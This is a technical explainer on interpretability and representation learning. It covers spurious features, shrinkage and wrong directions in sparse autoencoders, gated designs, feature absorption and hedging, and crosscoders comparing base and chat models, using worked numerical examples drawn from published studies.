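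This slowdown begins earlier when the spurious feature is simpler, because simpler spurious features produce larger gradients at the start and the network learns them sooner. The network then spends more of its training with the reduced gradient, and if data are limited, it learns the right feature less well. Qiu and colleagues also found that the neurons divided into two largely separate groups, one for each feature, and that a new last layer worked by reducing the weight on the spurious group. This would not have worked if the two features had been entangled, as in the invented network B.

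### When the labels are noisier than the shortcut

Errors in the labels can weaken a feature that was in the representation to begin with. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse this for a two-layer linear network. In the simplest version there is one right feature x₁, with a standard deviation of 1, and the recorded label is y = x₁ + c, where c is noise. In training there is also a spurious feature x₂ = y + s, where s is independent noise. In use the connection is broken and x₂ is just s. If c and s have standard deviations σ_c and σ_s, the prediction with the lowest training error is

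αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, where α = σ_s²/(σ_c² + σ_s²).

The network relies more on whichever feature is less noisy. Suppose its first layer has a single output, so this sum is the whole representation, up to scale. With σ_c = 0.1 and σ_s = 0.5, α is about 0.96, and in use the signal from x₁ is 50 times as large as the noise from s. If the two noise levels are swapped, α falls to about 0.04 and the signal is only 0.4 times as large as the noise. A new last layer can only multiply the sum by a constant, so it cannot repair the second case.

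For wider networks, Ye and colleagues prove that if σ_c is below σ_s, the error after refitting approaches a limit of at most 1 + σ_c²/σ_s² times the lowest possible error. If σ_c is above σ_s, the error can stay far above the minimum.

They tested this by deliberately flipping labels. Starting from an ImageNet model, they fitted a new last layer before and after ordinary training on Waterbirds, where the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of training images. With correct labels, training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. With 6% of labels wrong, slightly more than the share of mismatched images, training lowered accuracy, and with 10% wrong it did so by 5.5 points. On CelebA, training still helped with 10% of labels wrong, but the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

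One remedy is to freeze a share of the pretrained features during training and train the rest. With 10% of labels wrong on Waterbirds, freezing a quarter of the features gave 92.4% after refitting the last layer, versus 87.6% for ordinary training. Freezing all of them gave 93.1%, so the pretrained model had already represented the birds well, and ordinary training had made that information harder to recover.

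### Scale and the choice of features

Rescaling a representation cannot improve the best possible last layer, but it can change which last layer the fitting procedure finds, because the procedure penalises large weights. If two features have equally clear signals, one of ±1 with noise 0.5 and the other of ±0.1 with noise 0.05, the second needs a weight ten times as large to have the same influence on the output. Under the common penalty on squared weights, its penalty is then a hundred times as large. The fitted layer therefore relies more on features with large variation, which are often the easy ones.

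Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, remove this preference by whitening, which rescales the representation so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and vary equally. They then fit the last layer on the original, unbalanced training data. On Waterbirds, without group labels or knowledge of the spurious feature, this raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over a fit without whitening. It also helped on CelebA.

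Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words are not an especially simple feature, or because the task requires them. It helps only if the spurious feature is the one with more variation, and it can also magnify directions that contain only noise. Results were similar for two newer models, a vision transformer and the language model DeBERTa-v3-base. Both are very small compared with current language models, so it is uncertain how much whitening would help larger models.

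## Rescaling activations when the directions are wrong

A new last layer can reweight the directions a representation already contains, but cannot change them. Sparse autoencoders allow a cleaner test of this limit because each latent has a strength and a direction, and researchers can correct one while holding the other fixed.

### The encoder, the dictionary and the loss

An SAE has two halves. For an activation vector a, the encoder computes the strength of every latent in a single step:

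fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(a − b) + cᵢ).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, and the constant cᵢ sets how easily the latent switches on. The decoder adds the dictionary directions, multiplied by these strengths, to the constant vector b, which gives the reconstruction â. The standard loss is then

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

and researchers call its second term the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues keep every dᵢ at length one during training. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its strengths and double the lengths of its directions, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

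An SAE can have errors in its activation strengths, in its dictionary directions, or in the encoder directions and constants that determine which latents are active. Rescaling can correct only the activation strengths.

### How the penalty causes shrinkage

Suppose that only one feature is present, with true strength g, and that the SAE has learned its direction exactly. The loss is then (f − g)² + λf. Its slope is 2(f − g) + λ, which is zero at

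f = g − λ/2.

The latent's activation f falls short of the feature's strength g by λ/2, however strong the feature is. If g is below λ/2, the loss is lowest at f = 0, so the latent stays off.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with drawing attention to shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey measured it in Pythia-70m, a small language model whose activation vectors have d = 512 entries. Their loss divides the squared error by d and multiplies the total strength by c = 0.002. Multiplying the whole loss by d puts it in the form above, with λ = cd = 1.024, so every active latent shrinks by 0.512. A feature of strength 1 is reconstructed with strength 0.488, and one of strength 3 with strength 2.488.

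If a latent's activation is 0.488 on one input and 2.488 on another, and the correct values are 1 and 3, no single multiplier corrects both. The first needs a multiplier of 2.05 and the second 1.21. The multiplier that minimizes the squared error is about 1.24, which gives 0.60 and 3.08 and leaves almost a third of the original squared error. Adding 0.512 whenever the latent is active corrects both exactly.

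Neither method helps with a feature weaker than 0.512. Its latent is zero, as it is when the feature is absent, so no function of the latent's value can distinguish the two cases.

### What an error of direction leaves behind

Now suppose that the learned direction d is off by an angle θ from the feature's true direction u. The activation is gu, but the latent can only produce multiples of d. The multiple closest to gu is at f = g cos θ, and the error that remains is at right angles to d, with a squared length of

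g² sin² θ.

No matter how a developer rescales this latent, the reconstruction still misses a fraction sin² θ of the feature's squared length. This fraction is 3.0% when θ is 10°, 11.7% at 20° and 25% at 30°.

With the penalty included, the best strength is g cos θ − λ/2 and the squared error is g² sin² θ + (λ/2)². The error from shrinkage, (λ/2)², is the same for every active feature, while the error from direction, g² sin² θ, grows with the square of the feature's strength. With Wright and Sharkey's settings and an angle of 20°, removing the shrinkage eliminates 69% of the squared error for a feature of strength 1, but only 20% for a feature of strength 3.

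In a large dictionary, other latents can supply some of what a latent with the wrong direction leaves out. This improves the reconstruction but raises L0, the average number of active latents per input, so researchers usually compare SAEs at equal L0.

### Rescaling a trained autoencoder

Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the output of each of Pythia-70m's six layers. In five layers, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an unbiased but imperfect reconstruction is also shorter than the original on average, so shrinkage does not explain all of the shortfall. A reconstruction that misses 10% of the squared length, for example, has about 95% of the original length.

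To correct the shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey inserted a multiplier for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, switched off the penalty, and then trained selected parts of the SAE further. The table gives average results over the six layers. The perplexity gap is how much worse the language model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations.

| Parameters in further training | Squared error removed | Perplexity gap closed |
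|---|---|---|
| All the original ones, with the penalty still on (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Multipliers only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Multipliers and the decoder's constant b | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Multipliers, b and the dictionary directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Three other variants also trained some or all of the encoder, and in all three the number of active latents rose sharply, even when the constants were the only part of the encoder that could change. Only the penalty had kept latents off. Without it, training switches on more of them because each additional latent nearly always reduces the squared error slightly. Developers who fine-tune this way therefore have to freeze the encoder, which preserves any errors the penalty left in it.

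The improvements were small. In the first layer, training the multipliers and the decoder raised the average length of the reconstructions from 89% to 98% of the original, but the squared error fell by only 3%. The dictionary directions moved little even though training could change them. The average cosine between a direction before and after fine-tuning was 0.983, or an angle of about 11°. Each latent was still active on the same inputs, so training could only find the best direction for that fixed pattern of activity.

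The shrinkage formula also described only part of what fine-tuning changed. In the one layer that Wright and Sharkey analysed closely, the amount fine-tuning added to a latent's average strength was almost unrelated to that strength (a correlation of −0.08, using logarithms), as expected if the shortfall is constant. But latents that were active more often gained more (a correlation of 0.57), which the formula does not predict.

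The best of these repairs left about nine tenths of the squared error. Some of that error may come from wrong directions and some from a dictionary that is too small, but this experiment cannot separate the two.

### Gated autoencoders

An ordinary encoder does two jobs with one number. A strength above zero means that the feature is present, and its size means how strongly. The first job needs a penalty, because otherwise too many latents would be active, but in the second the penalty only causes error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore designed the gated SAE, which separates the two. For each latent it computes a gate value and a magnitude:

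πᵢ = eᵢ·(a − b) + cᵢ

mᵢ = ReLU(exp(rᵢ) eᵢ·(a − b) + kᵢ).

The latent's strength is mᵢ if πᵢ is positive and zero otherwise. Both formulas use the same encoder direction, so the design adds only two numbers per latent, a multiplier exp(rᵢ) and a constant kᵢ. The latent is therefore off below a threshold and has its full strength above it, whereas an ordinary SAE would subtract something from that strength.

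The training loss has three terms:

‖a − â‖² + λ(ReLU(π₁) + ReLU(π₂) + …) + ‖a − â′‖².

The first term is the squared error of the actual reconstruction, with no penalty on the magnitudes. The second penalises the gate values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues could not penalise the on-or-off decision itself, because it jumps between 0 and 1 and so provides no gradient. The second term alone would close every gate, so the third measures the error of another reconstruction, â′, which uses the positive gate values as strengths.

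In the one-feature example, the gate value settles at g − λ/2, so it shrinks exactly as before. But the SAE now uses only the sign of the gate value, so the magnitude of a feature stronger than λ/2 can equal g, while weaker features still disappear.

The third term uses a frozen copy of the dictionary, so the shrunken gate values cannot influence the dictionary directions. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this term adjust the dictionary too, the SAE performed worse. This is direct evidence that the penalty can damage directions as well as strengths. The term is also necessary. 98% of the latents never became active when Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues tested a later version of the design without it (*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

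Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ordinary SAEs on three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The third loss term makes each training step of a gated SAE take about 50% more compute, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. The gated SAEs showed essentially no shrinkage where the researchers measured it. At many points in the models, the gated SAEs also needed only half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. In a blind comparison, human raters found the gated SAEs' latents roughly as interpretable as those of the ordinary SAEs, or more so.

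### The frozen-direction test

This improvement could have come entirely from better activation strengths. To test this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took ordinary SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, froze all their weights, and learned only the multiplier and constant that the gated design uses to compute magnitudes. The corrected SAE had the same architecture as a gated SAE of equal size, but it kept the directions from ordinary training.

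Rajamanoharan and colleagues judged the result by loss recovered, a measure of how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstructions. It is 0% for reconstructions that are all zeros and 100% for perfect ones. The correction removed the shrinkage, but at a given L0 it gave only a small part of the gated SAE's advantage in loss recovered. Most of that advantage came from training with the gated design from the start, and they attribute this to better encoder and dictionary directions.

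The test is stronger than Wright and Sharkey's in one respect, because it compares the corrected SAE with one that shows how much improvement was possible. But freezing the ordinary SAE also left the set of active latents on each input unchanged. Ordinary SAEs tend to have many barely active latents, which raise L0 and contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that a simple way of pruning them might close some of the gap. So the test shows that correcting strengths is not enough, but not how much of the remaining difference is due to the dictionary and how much to the encoder.

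### A better encoder for the same dictionary

One way to separate the two is to discard the encoder and keep the dictionary. In this method, called inference-time optimisation, a search algorithm looks for the combination of at most k dictionary directions, with positive strengths, that reconstructs each activation vector with the smallest squared error. Finding the best combination exactly would take far too long, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues used gradient pursuit, which adds one direction at a time and readjusts the strengths after each addition.

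When this search replaced both encoders, gated dictionaries kept only a small advantage at most values of k, and the best ordinary dictionary was comparable to the best gated one. This is evidence that ordinary training does not ruin the dictionary. Much of the gated design's benefit apparently comes from an encoder that makes better use of directions that ordinary training can also find.

However, the best ordinary dictionary came from a weakly penalised SAE, with an L0 of about 99. Dictionaries from SAEs trained at an L0 of about 100 beat those from SAEs trained at about 10, even when the search could use only ten directions. A developer who replaced the encoder of a heavily penalised SAE would therefore still have a worse dictionary. Inference-time optimisation is also a much larger change than rescaling, because it chooses the active latents again for every input.

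A simple example shows why a search should beat an encoder. Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at 120° to one another, and at most two are present at once. To measure the first feature correctly, its encoder direction e₁ must satisfy e₁·d₁ = 1, so that the strength is right when the feature is alone, and e₁·d₂ = e₁·d₃ = 0, so that the other features do not interfere. But the three directions add up to zero, so e₁·d₁ = −e₁·d₂ − e₁·d₃ = 0, which contradicts the first requirement. No encoder of this kind can therefore be right on every input, but a search can, because only one combination of at most two positive strengths produces any given point in the plane.

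O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved a general version of this result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They also tested it on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, inference-time optimisation recovered the features' strengths more accurately than either a standard encoder or a larger network. When the SAE had to learn its own dictionary, inference-time optimisation did about as well as the standard encoder. Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than both. It also searches for the features' strengths during training, so it learns a different dictionary.

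In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) examined the learned dictionaries directly. They generated data from known directions, trained several kinds of SAE on it, and replaced each encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty separately for each input. They matched each latent to a feature and scored the results by the average correlation between recovered and true strengths, which ignores errors of scale.

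| Dictionary | Method of finding strengths | Correlation with true strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by an SAE | The SAE's own encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned using FISTA during training | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95 |
| True directions | FISTA | close to 1 |

The SAEs' dictionary vectors were almost exactly the right length, but their average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the kind of SAE. By the angle formula, a latent with a cosine of 0.93 misses 14% of its feature's squared length, and one with a cosine of 0.33 misses 89%. Varying the strength of FISTA's penalty over three orders of magnitude helped only modestly.

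These SAEs were not especially good. Two of the kinds kept about 90% of their latents active, so they had hardly learned sparse representations, and better-trained SAEs might have improved the search results. Learning directions is also hard with other methods. With 5,000 features, the dictionaries that Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned using FISTA had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true directions.

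A better encoder may help more during training than afterwards, because during training it helps determine the dictionary. Inference errors distort the signal that updates the directions, and poor directions limit what the encoder can recover. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with BeFOND, a model that has no encoder. BeFOND adjusts its latents repeatedly for each input, so that one latent can reduce the evidence for another that overlaps with it. It also learns directions for rare features faster than ordinary gradient descent does.

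On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND detected concepts with single latents better than the other SAEs in the comparison. With a dictionary of 524,000 latents, it matched a set of published SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens, while those SAEs were trained on 8 billion. BeFOND learns a new dictionary, so these gains do not show that a search would improve an already trained one. According to Vafaii and colleagues, earlier methods that work out the strengths step by step for each input have had mixed results on language models.

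### Why good reconstruction is weak evidence of good directions

One recent result seems to contradict the frozen-direction test. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model that represented 22 of 32 possible features in only 8 dimensions. Bal then froze the dictionary and the choice of active latents, and adjusted only the strengths to minimise squared error on 5,000 new activations. In an SAE trained with the L1 penalty, strengths rose by 22.5% on average, and Bal reports that this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap.

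The word "gap" is misleading here because Bal's percentage appears to be the reduction in the SAE's own squared error, whereas the gap in the frozen-direction test was the difference between a corrected SAE and a better one. Bal gives the same figure for a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, so it cannot measure a difference between the two SAEs.

For the TopK SAE, the reduction was 65%, although its strengths hardly changed on average. Much of the improvement in both SAEs may therefore come from fitting the strengths to each input separately, which corrects both strengths that are too high and strengths that are too low. Wright and Sharkey's multipliers could not do this because each latent had one multiplier for all inputs. This probably helps explain why the multipliers removed only 6% of the squared error, though the two experiments also differ greatly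 in scale.

The two SAEs differed in their directions. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. At an L0 of about 4, the TopK SAE recovered all 22 features in each of three training runs, while the L1 SAE recovered 77% on average. Adjusting activation strengths doesn't change these scores. The threshold is fairly lenient, since a direction with a cosine of 0.90 misses 19% of a feature's squared length.

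Together, Bal's figures suggest that the squared error can depend little on the directions. The L1 SAE began with an average squared error of 0.0143 and the TopK SAE with 0.0106. Reductions of 91% and 65% would leave roughly 0.0013 and 0.0037, so the L1 SAE, which has the worse directions, would end up with about a third of the TopK SAE's error. This estimate is rough because the starting errors are averages over three runs and the reductions come from a single comparison. It is plausible, though, because on average only about one of the 22 features is present at a time, and each SAE has about four active latents, which can combine to imitate a direction that none of them has.

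SAEs trained on real networks can also reconstruct well with poor directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose dictionary directions started at random and were kept close to those values throughout training. They explained as much of the variance in the activations as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and only 6% less than unrestricted SAEs of the same design. Explained variance, the measure researchers most often use to compare SAEs, is therefore weak evidence that training has found meaningful directions.

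This affects how much we can conclude from the experiments with inference-time optimisation. Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared dictionaries by how well a language model performed when its activations were replaced with each dictionary's reconstructions. Two dictionaries that score similarly on that measure could still differ in how many features they represent correctly.

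A powerful search may even make the problem worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report, without endorsing, the argument that encoders should be simple because a language model probably cannot use features that only a long search can recover. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since many layers of computation produce a model's activations. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with a larger network as the encoder, and the latents had a median score of 0.83 on an automated interpretability test, compared with about 0.6 for a standard SAE.

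In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the true feature directions poorly. They trained five kinds of SAE on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The one with the lowest error used matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction that best fits whatever the reconstruction still lacks. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, increasing the overlap between them, its reconstructions improved further but its directions got worse, because matching pursuit was using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

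Their benchmark also gives some evidence in favor of the L1 penalty. When the strength of each feature varied widely from one input to the next, ordinary L1 SAEs recovered the directions better than any other kind, despite their shrinkage. In Bal's toy model, too, the L1 SAE with the strongest penalty recovered the most features, 77% compared with 15% for the weakest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the opposite when they judged dictionaries by reconstruction. A stronger penalty always increases shrinkage, but the quality of the directions also depends on other things, such as whether L0 suits the data and whether features tend to occur together.

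### Latents that stay at zero

Rescaling also cannot fix a latent that stays inactive when its feature is present, even if the latent's direction is right. In a repeat of the experiment, Bal's TopK SAE again recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matching latent never activated when the feature was present alone. Its direction was nearly perfect, with a cosine above 0.999 ignoring sign. The toy model had stored certain pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned a single latent for each pair. Because a latent's strength cannot be negative, it responded to only one of the two features.

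Multiplying a strength of zero has no effect, and adding a constant would switch the latent on for the wrong inputs. The direction was still usable, because when Bal set the latent to a negative value by hand, the model's output for the silent feature rose strongly, with little effect on the other features. The latent can therefore be used to steer the model even though it never detects the feature.

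Wieciech and colleagues remove this restriction by changing the design before training. Their gated SAE has a threshold on each side of zero, so one latent can take positive or negative strengths along the same direction. On activations from two language models, it explained nearly as much of the variance as a standard gated SAE with twice as many latents, or slightly more, and far fewer of its latents were permanently inactive. Reviewers who did not know which SAE a latent came from rarely found that its two sides had opposite meanings, so much of the reduction in latents seems to come from storing unrelated features on the same line.

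## When the training objective favours the wrong features

Shrinkage persists through training because the loss is lowest when the strengths are too weak. Training can also produce the wrong features, because on some data a dictionary of wrong features has a lower loss than the right one. More training with that loss does not help. A correction has to change something other than the amount of training, such as the loss, the number of latents, or how many of them may be active at once.

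### Absorption

Absorption affects hierarchical features, where the specific one never appears without the general one. For example, every pig is a mammal, and the word "snake" always starts with S. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes how a latent for words starting with S might activate on 95% of them but fail to activate on an arbitrary 5%, which other latents cover instead.

Suppose u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors representing the features "starts with S" and "snake", and each feature has strength 1 when present. Words starting with S make up 25% of inputs, and "snake" makes up 5%. The right dictionary is d₁ = u₁ and d₂ = u₂. In the absorbed solution, d₁ is still u₁, but the first latent's encoder direction is u₁ − u₂, so it switches off on "snake". The second latent has direction d₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and supplies both features.

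| Input | Share of inputs | Right dictionary: active latents | Right dictionary: total strength | Absorbed: active latents | Absorbed: total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other words starting with S | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "snake" | 5% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The absorbed solution's penalty is lower, whether it is based on the total strength of the latents or the number that are active.

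Training can also get there gradually. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives a proof that uses a number δ, which runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption. In the example, the general latent has strength 1 − δ on "snake", and the specific latent supplies u₂ + δu₁. The total strength is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. An SAE that starts with the right dictionary therefore drifts away from it under the L1 penalty.

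Rescaling cannot repair this, because the general latent is at zero on "snake". The second latent still carries the information, so anyone who knows what it has absorbed can divide its strength by √2 and add the result to the general latent's strength, which gives the right value on every input. In a real SAE, the difficulty is finding out which latents have absorbed what. After manual inspection turned up cases that the original measure of absorption missed, *SAEBench* extended it to also cover partial absorption and features that several latents have absorbed between them.

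### Hedging

A narrower dictionary has fewer specific latents and so less absorption, but it causes a different error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on data containing two features. Ideally the latent would represent only the more common feature, but in most cases it learned a mixture of the two, which they call hedging.

The reason is the squared error. Suppose the latent is active exactly when feature 1 is present. The lowest error comes from setting the constant vector b to the average activation when the latent is off, and choosing the latent's direction so that the total equals the average activation when it is on. The latent then contains an amount of feature 2 equal to

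P(feature 2 | feature 1 present) − P(feature 2 | feature 1 absent).

This difference has the same sign as the correlation between the features, and it agrees with what the SAEs learned.

| Relation between the features | P(2), 1 present | P(2), 1 absent | Difference | What the latent learned besides feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | nothing (feature 2 went into b) |
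| Feature 2 needs feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | some of feature 2, unless the penalty was strong |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative amount of feature 2 |

A stronger L1 penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, a latent that responds to feature 2 also switches on when feature 2 appears alone, which adds to the penalty. In a hierarchy, feature 2 never appears alone, and a negative component does not make the latent switch on more often, so neither adds to the penalty in this way.

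With a second latent, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly. But when the features form a hierarchy, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, added 64 new latents to each, and continued training. They reasoned that if an old latent had been compensating for a missing feature, its direction should change once that feature had its own latent. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, subtracted the movement along random directions, and compared the result with that of a copy of the SAE given the same further training but no new latents. They found much more hedging in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but there was some at every width they tried, up to 65,536.

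In one case, a single added latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files. Further training with the same loss therefore reduced an existing error, but only after the extra latent had changed which dictionary had the lowest loss.

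### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption. Their latents form nested groups, such as the first 128 and the first 512, and each group has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. If a general latent in the smallest group failed to activate on "snake", that group would have no specific latent to make up for it, so the loss would rise.

But the smallest group is a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption subtracts the specific features from the general latent's encoder while hedging adds them, so the right balance could cancel both errors. They gave each group's loss its own weight. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect latents, while much higher or lower weights led to hedging or absorption.

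They then trained SAEs with five nested groups on Gemma-2-2b, the largest with 32,768 latents, and gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including how well single latents detect known concepts, and still scored well on absorption. However, scores on a test of removing spurious correlations were higher with more weight on the inner groups, which the researchers could not fully explain. They also show that one set of weights cannot always balance every hierarchy, because the right weight depends on how often the specific features occur.

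### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents for every feature can still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations across a batch of inputs. This lets researchers directly set L0, the average number of active latents per input, even to a non-integer value.

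Their smallest toy model had five features at right angles to one another, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2.0. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2.0 learned all five features exactly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of feature 0 was negative, and when it was zero, there was no mixing. The formula for hedging gives the same signs, because a latent that has to stay off for an input helps reconstruct it no more than a missing latent would.

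Most pairs of topics rarely occur together in language, so negative mixing could be common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component for Harry Potter. Steering a language model with this latent would also needlessly push it away from Harry Potter.

Mixing features in one latent can greatly reduce the error. Suppose feature 1 appears alone in 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 in another 40%, both with strength 1, and only one latent may be active. The right dictionary cannot reconstruct feature 2 when both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent points along 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂ instead, the error is 0.31 when feature 1 is alone and 0.08 when both are present, which lowers the average to 0.15.

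They also prove that if some inputs contain more features than the number of latents the SAE may use, the right dictionary is not even a local minimum, so a small step towards mixing always lowers the error. The proof leaves out the constant vector b, and it implies positive mixing even between uncorrelated features, which did not mix in the experiment. The constant probably explains the difference, because it supplies the average amount of each missing feature and the latents have to account only for departures from that average.

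In a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a sparse autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary limited to the same five latents per input. Setting L0 too low damaged every latent, while setting it too high also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

Correcting L0 late in training worked only when it had started too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved it gradually to the right value, 11, over 25,000 training steps, then trained for another 5,000 steps at that value. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 ended up with the right features. One that started at 2 still had many wrong ones, even though the new setting no longer favoured them. It was apparently stuck in a local minimum, a solution that any small change makes worse. Longer training at the right value might have fixed it, but a developer with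 such an SAE would probably do better to start again.

Lasting damage from a low L0 may explain why Rajamanoharan and colleagues got worse dictionaries from heavily penalised SAEs. In Bal's toy model, however, a stronger penalty gave better directions, probably because L0 was too high and the penalty brought it closer to the right value.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions, because latents that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also performed best across more than 100 tasks that involved detecting a known concept from a few latents. Most publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100,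 so many may contain mixed features.

The estimate is rough. In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the average cosine was almost flat over a wide range above 200. There may also be no single right value, because the best threshold can differ between latents. In the earlier tests on hedging, L0 mattered much less than the width of the dictionary, but those tests measured only the mixing that new latents could undo.

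### Crosscoders and concepts that only look new

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, usually a base model, which has only been pretrained, and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each latent has one strength for a given input but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. When a latent's base-model direction has a length near zero, researchers have taken the latent to be "chat-only", meaning that it represents a concept that chat-tuning introduced.

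Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many such concepts also exist in the base model. A crosscoder's L1 loss penalises each latent by its strength times the sum of the lengths of its two directions, and this can mislead in two ways.

One error is an extreme form of shrinkage. If a concept is much weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The other error, called latent decoupling, splits a shared concept into two latents, one for each model. Suppose a concept has strength α and the same direction of length one in both models. A single shared latent has a penalty of α(1 + 1) = 2α. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent have a combined penalty of α(1 + 0) + α(0 + 1), which is also 2α, and they reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does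 not favour the shared latent. If the concept also appears on some inputs in only one of the models, a correct description needs three latents (one shared and one for each model). When the number of latents is limited, training can then favour the misleading pair because it uses only two.

BatchTopK changes this by limiting the number of active latents, which favours the shared latent because it takes up one place while the pair takes up two. It also has no length penalty to shrink a weak base direction. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of each kind on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100.

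| Type of latent | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

To find out which chat-only latents were genuine, they used a method called latent scaling, which leaves the trained crosscoder unchanged. For a latent with strength f(x) and chat direction d, it finds the multiple β of f(x)d that best fits the base model's activations h(x):

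β = Σ f(x) d·h(x) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²),

where the sums run over all inputs. A second β, calculated in the same way for the chat model, serves as the comparison. If the ratio of the base value to the chat value is near zero, the concept is specific to the chat model, and if it is near one, both models contain it equally. Applying the same calculation to the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, since the missing concept is left over in the base model's error. Applying it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling, because other latents have supplied the concept there.

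By this test, most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were false and most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's were genuine. Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in two Llama 3 models. In the L1 crosscoder, they also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different inputs, so some of these pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept.

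The count of 134 is probably too low. BatchTopK favours shared latents, because a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The researchers compared the 3,176 BatchTopK latents most skewed towards the chat model with the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. More of the BatchTopK latents passed the test, however strict the researchers made it.

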